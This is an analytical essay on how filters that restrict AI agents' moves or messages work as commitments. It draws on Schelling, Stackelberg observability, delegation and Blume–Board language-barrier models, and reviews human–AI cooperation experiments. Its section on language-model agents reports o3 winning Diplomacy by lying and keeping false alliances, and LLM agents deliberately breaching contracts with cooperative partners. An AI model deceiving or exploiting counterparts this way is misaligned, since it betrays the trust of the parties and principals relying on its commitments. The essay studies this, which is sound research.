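A firm that filters out only moves that look senseless may still weaken its agent, because such moves can be useful as threats. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) describes a threat as a claim that one will do something one would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. In one of its examples, the player who moves first can take 2 and leave the other player 1. The second player threatens to answer that choice with a move that leaves both with 0. If the first player believes the threat, it picks its other option, which gives it 1. The second player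 never wants to carry out the threat, but a filter that barred the destructive reply would take the threat away.

### Schelling on commitment

A bar on yielding is a commitment in Schelling's sense, a voluntary and irreversible loss of freedom that changes what the other side expects. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) presents the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. If he only says he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $19,000, the house would then cost him $24,000, which is more than he thinks it is worth. A seller who knows about the bet can therefore either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

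Schelling also considers a buying agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. An AI agent whose filter blocks any offer above $16,000 is in much the same position. In both cases, the limit helps only if the seller can see it and understands that it can't change. Otherwise, Schelling writes, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing.

The seller can offer the person who holds the bet a small sum to cancel it, and filters have a similar weakness. A florist that meets a bakery agent that will not give way can contact the bakery's owner, who may be able to change the setting in a few minutes. The filter then commits the agent but not the bakery. The commitment is stronger if the supplier controls the setting, or if the booking window closes before anyone can reach the owner.

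Schelling shows that a finite penalty can commit a player without making a move impossible, if the penalty is large enough to change the player's choice. In the delivery game, any penalty above 1 for yielding would be enough, because the bakery would then get less than 0 by yielding to an insistent florist and 0 by insisting. A trained reluctance to yield could therefore have the same effect as a filter, provided the florist knew how strong the reluctance was.

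Schelling imagines people who bargain by letter, where a final offer binds its writer on signing but reaches the other side only later. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and the sale is lost. Secret filters can cause the same kind of failure. Suppose each agent at the loading bay has a filter that bars it from yielding with probability $p$, and neither can see the other's filter. When $p$ is below 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which free agents yield often enough that each agent insists half the time on average. Both then insist in a quarter of meetings, as in the mixed equilibrium without filters. When $p$ is above 1/2, free agents always yield, so both agents insist with probability $p^2$. At 80%, the booking fails 64% of the time, and a filtered agent averages 0.8 while a free one averages 1.4. A filter is therefore a disadvantage when most agents have one, although an agent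 would get 4 if it alone had a filter and the other agent knew.

Most real filters also leave an agent more than one move, so they commit it only to a set of actions. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study a leader who can commit only to certain subsets of her actions. If the available subsets divide a range of actions into separate intervals, her payoff stays between what she would get by moving first and what she would get if both players moved at once. With other collections of subsets, she may do worse than in her worst equilibrium without commitment. So not every visible filter gives an agent the advantage Schelling described for a visible bar.

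### Does a commitment survive a noisy signal?

Schelling equates commitment with the power to move first. Economists often study that power in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts and a follower sees the action before responding. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, use a small game that makes the reasoning easy to follow. The leader and the follower each play S or C, and the payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first:

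| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. The leader does better with C whatever the follower plays, so if both choose at the same time, both play C and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader plays S, the follower copies it, and the leader gets 4.80.

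Now suppose the follower's signal is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it will treat a C signal as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then get 6.40 by switching to C, so the follower's certainty was unjustified. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one where both play C and the follower ignores the signal. In general, the equilibria without randomising are exactly those of the simultaneous-move game, according to Huck and Müller, provided the follower always has a single best response.

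In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. When the signal is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, Huck and Müller's game has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The follower always plays S after an S signal, and plays S with probability $(1-4\varepsilon)/(2-4\varepsilon)$ after a C signal. At 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time and gets about 4.78, almost as much as with a perfect signal. The leader plays C with the same probability that the signal is wrong, so a C signal is equally likely to come from a real C or a misread S. This makes the follower indifferent between its two replies and therefore willing to randomise.

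Both results are correct, so the dispute is about which equilibrium to expect. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, partly support van Damme and Hurkens. They show that, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, a game with small noise always has an equilibrium close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game. (An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans are best responses at every point the game could reach, which rules out empty threats.) Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, come closer to Bagwell, since almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they examined allow the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage. Participants in Huck and Müller's laboratory study, by contrast, moved towards the leader's preferred outcome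 as they gained experience.

At the loading bay, noise does less harm than in Bagwell's example, because the outcome in which the bakery insists and the florist yields is already an equilibrium when both move at once, and it remains one when the signal is noisy. But the bakery can no longer be sure of that outcome. If the florist sees the filter perfectly, the bakery can guarantee itself a payoff of 4 by installing a filter that bars yielding. With a noisy signal, there is also an equilibrium in which the florist expects no filter, dismisses any report of one as an error, and insists. Installing the filter would then bring the bakery 0, so it does not install one, as the florist expected.

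That reasoning requires a florist who is certain that no bakery has the filter. If a supplier gives the filter to some customers for its own reasons, the florist has a positive prior and Bayes' rule applies. Let the report be wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. After a report that the filter is present, its probability is

$$\frac{p(1-\varepsilon)}{p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon},$$

which is above 1/2 whenever $p$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. With a prior of 20% and 1% noise, a report raises the probability to 96%, so the florist yields. With a prior of 0.5%, it rises only to 33% and the florist may go on insisting. A slightly unreliable notice can therefore still protect a filtered agent if the filter is more common than errors in the notice. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, studies a richer model of this kind, in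 which the follower is unsure of the leader's type and also sees its action imperfectly.

Having to spend a little time or money to observe a move can be as harmful as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe the action at all. A florist that is sure what the bakery's published settings will show has no reason to spend time or money checking them, and a bakery that expects no check has no reason to commit. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational and sometimes choose worse options. An AI agent that samples its moves may fit that assumption better than perfect rationality, but that is a guess until someone tests it in this setting.

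### Public and secret instructions to a delegate

Firms delegated decisions to people long before they had AI agents. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes how a player can commit to an action by hiring an agent with irreversible instructions. An agent's own interests can also commit the player. In an example in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a player who decides for himself gets 1, because the other player can count on him to give way. If he irrevocably delegates the decision to someone with different incentives, the other player gives way instead, and the first player gets 5, or 3 after paying the delegate 2.

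Economists mostly treat the instructions as a contract that pays the delegate according to the outcome. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) assume that these contracts are common knowledge and show that every Pareto optimal outcome of a game can then become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium when delegates play it. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the delivery game, it is Pareto optimal for both firms to yield, but this is not an equilibrium when the firms play for themselves.

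Filters could achieve something similar if firms published their settings and could make them depend on each other, though this would not make the outcome unique. Suppose each filter bars insisting when the other firm has published the same rule, and bars yielding when it has not. If both firms publish the rule, both agents yield and each firm gets 3. Neither firm gains by dropping the rule, because the other firm's agent would then have to insist, and the firm that dropped it would get at most 1.

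None of this works if the instructions are secret. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that under certain conditions contracts that outsiders cannot observe do not serve as commitments, because the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with and without the delegate. The florist cannot respond to an instruction it cannot see, so the bakery's owner has to take the florist's behaviour as given. If the florist insists, a secret bar on yielding lowers the bakery's payoff from 1 to 0, so the owner would not install it. If the florist yields, an unfiltered agent would insist anyway, so the filter adds nothing.

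Katz's negative result requires common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems between an employer and an agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He shows that secret contracts can sometimes work as commitments if these conditions fail. For filters, it is probably a more important limit that the result covers only instructions an owner picks for strategic advantage. A bakery that installed a filter because customers complained did not choose it as a best response to the florist, so the filter is a type in the sense of the delivery game. A secret bar can then leave the bakery with a payoff of 3 or 0 that it would not get if the florist knew about the bar.

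*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) describes another way around Katz's result. Outsiders may see that someone has hired a delegate even if they can't read the contract. In the paper's example, a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses those amounts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person accepts the low offer, since $1 is better than nothing. She can instead hire a delegate on either a tough contract, which pays the delegate only for accepting high offers or rejecting low ones, or a weak contract, which pays for accepting any offer.

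If the proposer can see a tough contract, he makes the high offer. If he sees only the delegate, a low offer gives him $5 when the contract is weak and nothing when it is tough, while a high offer gives him $1 either way. The high offer is therefore better if he thinks the probability of a tough contract is above 4/5. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he should think so, because hiring a delegate costs money and a responder who wanted only the low offer could have accepted it herself. As long as the total cost of hiring is below $4, delegation makes sense only with a tough contract, so the hiring is evidence that the secret contract is tough.

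The argument is much weaker when a firm has other reasons to use a delegate. Firms rent AI agents to save time, so a florist that meets one learns little about the agent's instructions. The florist would learn more if it could see that the firm had paid extra for a custom filter with no obvious use apart from bargaining.

### When secrecy helps and when it hurts

The useful comparison is between what the counterpart does now and what it would do if it knew about the filter. Let $b$ be the counterpart's move, $t$ the set of actions the filter permits and $u(a,b)$ the filtered agent's payoff from action $a$. The most it can get against $b$ is

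$$V_t(b) = \max_{a \in t} u(a,b).$$

Secrecy helps the filtered agent if $V_t$ is higher for the counterpart's present move than for the move it would make with full knowledge, and hurts if $V_t$ is lower. It makes no difference if the two moves are the same, either because the counterpart's belief is already on the relevant side of the threshold or because the filter bars only a dominated move. If the bakery's filter bars insisting, its $V_t$ is 3 when the florist yields and 1 when the florist insists. A florist that knows of this bar insists, so secrecy helps the bakery if the florist would otherwise yield. If the filter bars yielding, $V_t$ is 4 when the florist yields and 0 when it insists. A florist that knows of this bar yields, so secrecy hurts the bakery if the florist would otherwise insist.

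Hiding a bar on fighting and publishing a bar on giving in is right for the delivery game and for retaliation, where the counterpart behaves well only because it fears the barred move. The rule is wrong when fear of the barred move keeps the counterpart from cooperating. Schelling makes this point about promises, which can benefit the side that makes them because they let the other side safely choose something both prefer.

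Suppose the florist could leave a trolley at the bay overnight for both firms to use, giving each a benefit of 1. A free bakery agent would rent the trolley out, gaining the bakery 2 and losing the florist 1. If the florist takes the trolley home, both get 0. Leaving it is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ to the florist, where $p$ is now the probability that the bakery's agent has a filter against renting out other people's property. The florist leaves the trolley only if $p$ is at least 1/2. A bakery with the filter therefore gets 1 if the florist knows about the filter, but 0 if the florist thinks it unlikely, even though the filter bars a hostile move.

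The secret ballot shows how much a bar on giving in can depend on the other side knowing about it. Schelling explains that voters must be unable to prove how they voted, not just allowed to keep it secret, because otherwise someone could pay or threaten them for proof. The bar protects voters because would-be bribers and bullies know that voters cannot supply proof. A bully who thought proof was possible might still threaten a voter, who would have no way to show that she had complied.

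## Experiments with counterparts known to be restrained

In theory, a counterpart takes more from an agent it knows cannot fight back. A direct test would pair two groups of players with the same filtered agent, tell only one group about the filter, and compare how they play. None of the following experiments does this. Most vary whether players think their partner is a machine, and people may treat a machine worse for reasons unrelated to what it can or cannot do.

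### People and cooperative machines

Earlier experiments had found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared two explanations. People might be protecting themselves from machines they expect to be selfish, or taking advantage of machines they expect to cooperate. The researchers ran nine experiments with 1,975 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market.

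In their Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player chooses either 70 points each or 100 for herself and none for the first player. With a human partner, 75% of second players chose the equal split, but with an AI partner only 34% did. Since 83% had predicted that the AI would cooperate and 79% had predicted that a human would, mistrust does not explain the gap.

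These players knew that they faced an AI, but nobody had told them it was restrained. The instructions described an AI whose developers wanted it to respond to outcomes much as people do. The researchers made it cooperate as often as people had in the same role, which was about 74% of the time as first player. In LMU's press release, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, senior author Ophelia Deroy says that people who realise a robot will cooperate "no matter what" will use it for their own ends. The experiment did not test this claim, though it may be true, because the AI sometimes defected and the players had no reason to think it would always cooperate.

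The human pairs in the Trust game are in one way better evidence about known restraint, because the first player has no move left after handing over the decision. The second player can therefore take the 100 points without risking retaliation, yet three-quarters of those with a human partner still shared. For most people, then, knowing that a partner can't retaliate is not enough reason to exploit them.

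The researchers also designed a game, called Reciprocity, in which the partner takes a risk purely to be kind. The partner gives up a safe payoff and lets the participant choose either two stars each or four for herself and none for the partner. Of 49 participants with a human partner, 43% chose to share, compared with 22% of 51 with an AI partner. Those who kept everything felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

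Their version of Chicken has the same structure as the delivery game. If both players yield, each gets 70. If only one insists, that player gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both insist, both get nothing. Insisting has the higher average payoff if the other player yields more than 40% of the time. Players yielded to humans 69% of the time and to the AI 56% of the time, although they expected about the same behaviour from both. Because the AI yielded as often as humans did, insisting was equally profitable against both. Players therefore seem to have insisted more against the AI because they cared less about its loss. In two later Chicken experiments, people cooperated more than before, which the researchers attribute partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic. The result for second players in the Trust game held up better.

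The gap between cooperation with humans and with AI mostly disappeared when players could not earn more by exploiting their partner. In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too, and would defect only to end up ahead of the partner. In this game, 86% of players cooperated with a human and 80% with an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

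The 2021 participants came from the United States. For a follow-up, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, gave 600 people in Japan translated versions of the same instructions and compared them with 604 of the earlier American participants:

| Share who cooperated | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, second player, United States** | 75% | 34% |
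| **Trust, second player, Japan** | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, United States** | 49% | 36% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, Japan** | 41% | 42% |

In Japan, neither gap between human and AI partners was statistically significant. But the researchers estimate that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, so some exploitation may exist in Japan too. There is stronger evidence, at least for the Trust game, that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. The researchers found only a correlation between guilt and less exploitation, so they cannot say whether guilt held people back.

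People in the two countries thus treated the same AI quite differently, even though they read the same description of it. A florist's prior about the bakery's filter would not capture that difference, because it concerns what players want rather than what they believe. How people treat an AI may also depend on who loses. In the Japanese study, no person received the AI's points, whereas a bakery loses a real delivery slot when its agent gives way. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer if its payoff determined a person's earnings. But in one version of the 2021 Trust game, participants still exploited the AI after reading that it earned money for an institution.

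### A bot with a true or false label

The experiments on exploitation changed the partner's label and kept its behaviour the same. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) varied both. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, 350 with another person and 348 with a bot. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

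The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged defection. People cooperated with it in 46% of their decisions, compared with 41% with human partners. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not the belief was true. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even among players whose partners had behaved identically.

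This bot could retaliate, so the results cannot show that people exploit a partner who can't. People who believed they faced a bot cooperated less throughout, even though many rounds of play should have corrected any assumption that a bot would let defection pass. The researchers also told 190 other participants that people tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made almost no difference.

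The label also affected the bot over the 50 rounds. S++ keeps an estimate of its expected payoff and becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as the estimate falls. The estimate fell further with people who knew they were playing a bot, because they defected more. In an experiment on filters, if the filtered agent learned during play, part of the measured effect would likewise come from changes in the agent's own behaviour.

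### Cars that have to give way

In traffic, a car's restraint matters more than whether a machine is driving it. Urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball modelled a crosswalk as a game of Chicken in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). Pedestrians today usually wait even when they have the right of way, because a driver may be drunk or distracted and the pedestrian has far more to lose in a collision. A self-driving car that always stops when it can removes most of that danger. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball's summary of the work, predicts that pedestrians will cross whenever they like as long as the car has enough distance to brake, and that driving in dense city centres will become slow.

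*Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* in The Drive, drawing on Millard-Ball's article, says that pedestrians can use the cars' restraint only if they can tell which cars have it. Suppose the harm to a pedestrian from a collision is 100,000 times the benefit of not waiting. She should then step out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 human drivers would fail to stop and that self-driving cars always stop. If she can't tell the cars apart, she should wait even when 95% of them are self-driving, because the average risk is still 1 in 20,000. More than 99% would have to be self-driving before she should step out. But if she can identify the self-driving cars, she should step out in front of every one of them from the first day they are on the road.

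The Register (2016) adds that people who don't know automated cars will defer to them will learn this by interacting with the cars. This is easier than discovering an AI agent's filter against insisting, since a pedestrian who steps off the kerb sees at once whether the car stops.

Millard-Ball offers a model but no data on how pedestrians behave. Karpus and colleagues (2025) cite research from China in which people considered it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle than one with a human driver. This suggests that a street experiment would have the same difficulty as the laboratory ones. If people step out more often in front of self-driving cars, they may be relying on the cars to brake, or they may mind less about inconveniencing a machine. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing how pedestrians behave around self-driving cars they believe to be cautious and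 around ones they believe to be assertive.

### Language-model agents

In June 2025 the media company Every released a version of the board game Diplomacy for language models. Seven models each control a European power in 1901. They exchange private and public messages, then submit their moves in secret, so a model can promise support and attack instead. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models and describes Anthropic's Claude as often choosing peace over victory. According to the team's launch text on Product Hunt, OpenAI's o3 won by lying, while Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play* reports that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns.

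A player that won't betray its allies can lose to one that will, even if no rival knows about the reluctance, because the liar gains from every ally it deceives. It is therefore not clear that o3 recognised Claude's reluctance and exploited it. The published rules do not provide for telling players about each other's limits. Claude's reluctance also came from the model itself rather than from a filter, so a rival could not have been sure that it would last.

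*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), the research paper on the project, has better controls. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of the same small model. o3 scored about the same as Kimi-K2 when messages were allowed, but 3.1 points higher without them, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had suspected that good relationships make a player reluctant to take territory from its allies. If they were right, promises can restrain even a model with a reputation for betrayal, at least in some games.

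One of their experiments comes close to telling an agent about another's limits. The model playing Turkey had to win over six powers that all regarded it as an enemy. In one condition, the researchers told it that a secret command would make the other players obey whatever instruction came next, which implies that they couldn't refuse. Turkey won over about as many rivals this way as with the best of five ordinary methods of persuasion, but relations improved by more than twice as much. However, Turkey received the command along with the claim, so the command's wording may have affected the other models regardless of what Turkey believed. The researchers also hadn't told the other players to obey it, so the claim was not true in the way that a claim about a working filter is.

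In other studies, models have to infer how a partner behaves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models faced opponents that defected at different rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and forgave occasional defections. Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated. So Llama 3 treated the safest opponent best, whereas a model that attacks any partner unable to retaliate would be expected to treat it worst. But Llama 3 may not have identified this opponent as safe, since an opponent that has cooperated in every round so far might still punish the first defection.

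*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found much more exploitation. Language-model agents acting as customers or suppliers earned well by frequently breaking the contracts they had agreed with cooperative partners. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the suppliers' looked deliberate. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not make the agents more reliable. The agents were also quick to respond when a partner broke the contract first, and did so in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. Because the cooperative partners behaved differently from those that broke contracts, the comparison cannot show what an agent would do if it merely learned that a partner could not break a contract.

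Researchers could test this with existing opponents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had models play cooperation games against 13 fixed strategies, including always cooperating and grim trigger. Like the filtered and free bakeries, these two opponents behave differently only after the model defects. An experimenter could tell some models which of the two they face, leave others to guess, and see which group defects sooner.

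A model might also fail to use the information. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which two GPT-3.5 agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated at high rates but hardly responded to the probability that the game would continue, which has the same role as the discount factor at the loading bay. An agent that ignores this probability may also ignore being told that its partner can't retaliate. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may respond differently.

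For current agents, the name of the partner's model could itself reveal a restraint. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, each structured as a simple game. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action with the best combined outcome for both sides 98% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2% of the time. An agent that had seen these figures and knew it faced Claude 4.5 Opus would have good reason to expect cooperation, even if it knew nothing about a filter. An experiment that disclosed both the model and its filter would therefore mix the effects of two kinds of restraint, the model's own tendency to cooperate and the filter.

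### How to test knowledge of a filter alone

A clean experiment could adapt the design of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. Every participant, whether a person or a language model, would know that the partner is an AI agent and would receive the same description of it. The experimenter would randomly give some agents a filter against retaliation and tell everyone what share of agents have it, such as one in five. The experimenter would then tell only half of the participants whether their own partner has the filter. This would give everyone the same prior without deceiving anyone.

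A useful experiment would give every participant a filtered partner but tell only some of them about the filter. Until someone defects, both groups see the same behaviour from their partners, so any difference in how soon they defect comes from the disclosure. Participants might also react to being told about any restriction, perhaps because it makes the agent seem weak. To test this, the experimenter could tell another group about a filter against a dominated move, such as the agent cancelling its own delivery. If that group also exploits its partners more than the uninformed group does, the cause is not the partner's inability to retaliate.

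The experiment would need roughly 375 participants in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 45% to 35%, which is about the size of the bot label's effect. Running a language model that many times is cheap, but runs of a single model only show how that model behaves. Because models can differ as much as Claude and Grok did in the prisoner's dilemmas, the experimenter would have to repeat the test on many models before drawing conclusions about AI agents in general.

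## Blocked messages and knowing that the other side knows

When a filter left the bakery's agent only one move, it made no difference whether the bakery's side knew what the florist's side knew. A filter on messages usually leaves the agent another option, even if that is only to stay silent. What the agent should do then depends on how the florist's agent will interpret it, which depends on what the florist's agent knows about the filter. The levels between mutual and common knowledge can therefore affect what the agents do.

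### A message that may be unavailable

*Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) studies a sender who has information that a receiver needs, and who privately learns which messages it can use. One message, which can be silence, is always available. The model was meant for people with limited vocabularies, but a filter that bars some messages has the same effect in it.

Their simplest example can be set at the loading bay. Suppose the bakery's van is equally likely to arrive at any moment between nine and ten, and only the bakery's agent knows when it will. The florist's agent decides when a porter who works for both shops comes to the bay. Both sides want the porter to arrive exactly when the van does, and each side's loss is the square of the gap in hours. The bakery's agent can send an alert that the van is late, or send nothing. But it may have a filter that blocks the alert, perhaps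 because the bakery bars all messages about where its drivers are.

Let $p$ be the probability that the alert is permitted. A free agent sends it if the van arrives later than some cutoff $\theta$, measured as a fraction of the hour, and otherwise stays silent. A filtered agent always stays silent. After an alert, the florist's agent knows that the van will arrive between $\theta$ and 1, so it picks the midpoint, $a_1 = (1+\theta)/2$. After silence, it has to average over a filtered agent, whose van could arrive at any time, and a free agent, whose van will arrive before $\theta$:

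$$a_0 = \frac{(1-p)\tfrac12 + p\theta\cdot\tfrac{\theta}{2}}{(1-p) + p\theta}.$$

If the van arrives exactly at the cutoff, the free agent must be indifferent between the two, so $\theta$ lies halfway between $a_0$ and $a_1$. Solving for it gives

$$\theta = \frac{4p + \sqrt{9-8p} - 3}{4p}.$$

At $p = 1/2$, the cutoff is about 0.618, and the porter comes at 0.427 after silence and at 0.809 after an alert. In clock times:

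| | Both know the alert is permitted | Both know the alert is barred | The florist knows only that it is a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free agent sends the alert if the van arrives after** | 9:30 | – | 9:37 |
| **Porter's time after silence** | 9:15 | 9:30 | 9:26 |
| **Porter's time after an alert** | 9:45 | – | 9:49 |

If both sides know the configuration, the expected loss is 0.021 with a free agent, which has no filter, and 0.083 with a filtered one, or 0.052 on average. If only the bakery's side knows it, the losses are 0.033 and 0.089, or 0.061 on average. Secrecy raises the expected loss for both kinds of agent, but by a much larger proportion for the free one.

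A florist's agent that has never considered a filter does even worse. It takes every silence to mean that the van is early and sends the porter at 9:15. This works well with an unfiltered agent but badly with a filtered one, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The two agents would do just as well if they never communicated and the porter always came at 9:30.

### Could not say it, or chose not to

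Half of all agents have a filter that blocks the alert, and 62% of the free ones choose not to send it. So when no alert arrives, the probability that the other agent has a filter is 0.5/0.809, or about 62%. The florist's agent can't tell which case it is in, so it sends the porter at 9:26. If it knew, it would send the porter at 9:30 for a filtered agent and at about 9:19 for a free one.

The free agent adjusts to this. If everyone knew it could send the alert, it would send one for a van due at 9:35, because the alert would bring the porter at 9:45 and silence would bring him at 9:15. When the filter is private, the alert brings him at 9:49, nearly fourteen minutes late, while silence brings him at 9:26, nine minutes early. The agent therefore stays silent about a van that is somewhat late, which makes its silence even harder to tell apart from a filtered agent's.

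Blume and Board call this a distortion of indicative meaning, meaning that the receiver would respond differently to a message if it learned which messages the sender had available. They show that every optimal equilibrium has this distortion when the two sides have the same interests and every set of messages that includes silence has some probability. Free agents could remove the distortion by no longer using the alert, but the loss would be greater than the gain. A free agent that starts to use an idle message passes on useful information. Other agents may already be using that message, but the receiver's response to it was already the best one for them, so they lose almost nothing if it changes slightly.

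The published version, *Language Barriers* (2013), adds that communication can be severely impaired even if it is common knowledge that the sender's messages are adequate. A receiver may know that the sender has enough messages without knowing which messages those are.

### Filters that make messages more believable

If the two sides want different things, a private filter can help both. Suppose the bakery's side wants the porter to come 18 minutes (0.3 hours) after the van, so that the driver can finish the paperwork first, while the florist's side wants the porter to meet the van. Without a filter, the bakery's ideal porter time for a van arriving at the cutoff, $\theta + 0.3$, would have to be halfway between $\theta/2$ and $(1+\theta)/2$. That gives $\theta = 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, which is before nine o'clock. The bakery's agent would therefore send the alert for every van, so the florist's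 agent would ignore it and send the porter at 9:30.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a filter blocks the alert, and only the bakery's side knows whether it does. There is then an equilibrium in which an unfiltered agent sends the alert only if its van is due after 9:13, and the porter comes at 9:26 after silence and at 9:37 after an alert. Silence no longer implies a very early van, because filtered agents are silent too, so an unfiltered agent with an early van has less reason to avoid it. If its van is due at 9:05, it would like the porter at 9:23, which is much closer to 9:26 than to 9:37. The florist's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.076, and the bakery's falls by the same amount. Both would lose this gain if the florist's side learned whether the filter was in place.

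The florist's loss depends on the chance of a filter. When that chance is about 15%, the loss falls to 0.070, the lowest that any neutral mediator passing messages between the two sides could achieve. In this model, that minimum is $b(1-b)/3$, where $b$ is the difference between the two sides' ideal times. Blume and Board show that some set of messages, with the right probabilities of being available, can always reach it.

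*Communication under language barriers* (Giovannoni and Xiong, 2019) generalises the result. There are always some barriers under which the best equilibrium is at least as good as any equilibrium without them, and sometimes it is strictly better. But a designer would have to choose those barriers for the particular conflict, and a firm that installs a filter after complaints has probably not done so. The paper also shows that under any barriers, messages with enough parts can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of the game without barriers. This second result requires that players can send messages several times, according to the summary in *Partial Language Competence* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2019). For example, two agents might let two polite greetings in a row stand for a barred alert, which would also defeat the purpose of the filter.

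Limits on messages can also help two agents share a slot. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) uses a version of Chicken in which both players get 4 if both yield and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 5 and the other gets 2. When the players understand each other perfectly, each can get at most 3.5, by using their messages as a joint coin toss over who insists. If each player instead has a one-in-three chance of not understanding the other's messages, and yields when that happens, both sometimes yield and the average payoff rises to 11/3, or about 3.67. This limit on understanding corresponds to a filter on incoming messages, but Blume also has a construction in which one player may be unable to send a particular message. The delivery game with the afternoon slot meets Blume's conditions for some gain of this kind.

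### Layers of knowledge when interests agree

So far, the bakery's agent has known whether the florist's agent knows the configuration. In a second example from *Language Barriers*, the sender is unsure whether the receiver knows. Suppose the bakery's agent can always send "early" or "late", and has a 50% chance of also being allowed to send "around half past". The florist's agent has a 50% chance of learning whether that third message is allowed. If it learns that all three messages are allowed, it responds to "early" by sending the porter at about 9:10. If it learns nothing, it sends the porter at about 9:13. The bakery's agent therefore cannot be sure when the porter will be sent if it says "early".

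Blume and Board (2013), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, add further layers. Their first example returns to silence and a single alert, with five equally likely states:

| State | Alert | What the two sides know | Cutoff | Porter after silence | Porter after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Barred | The florist's side cannot tell this from state 2 | – | 9:25 | – |
| 2 | Permitted | Only the bakery's side knows | 0.549 | 9:25 | 9:46 |
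| 3 | Permitted | The florist's side knows too, but the bakery's side is not aware of this | 0.549 | 9:16 | 9:46 |
| 4 | Permitted | The bakery's side knows that the florist's side knows, but the florist's side is not aware of this | 0.510 | 9:16 | 9:46 |
| 5 | Permitted | The florist's side knows this as well | 0.510 | 9:15 | 9:45 |

The bakery's agent cannot tell state 2 from state 3, so it must use one cutoff for both. The same is true of states 4 and 5. If it were common knowledge that the alert is permitted, the cutoff would be 0.5. Even in state 5, where each side knows much about what the other knows, the cutoff is 0.510. Blume and Board prove that in settings like this one, if the messages keep the same order of meaning in every state, the sender uses them optimally only if their availability is common knowledge.

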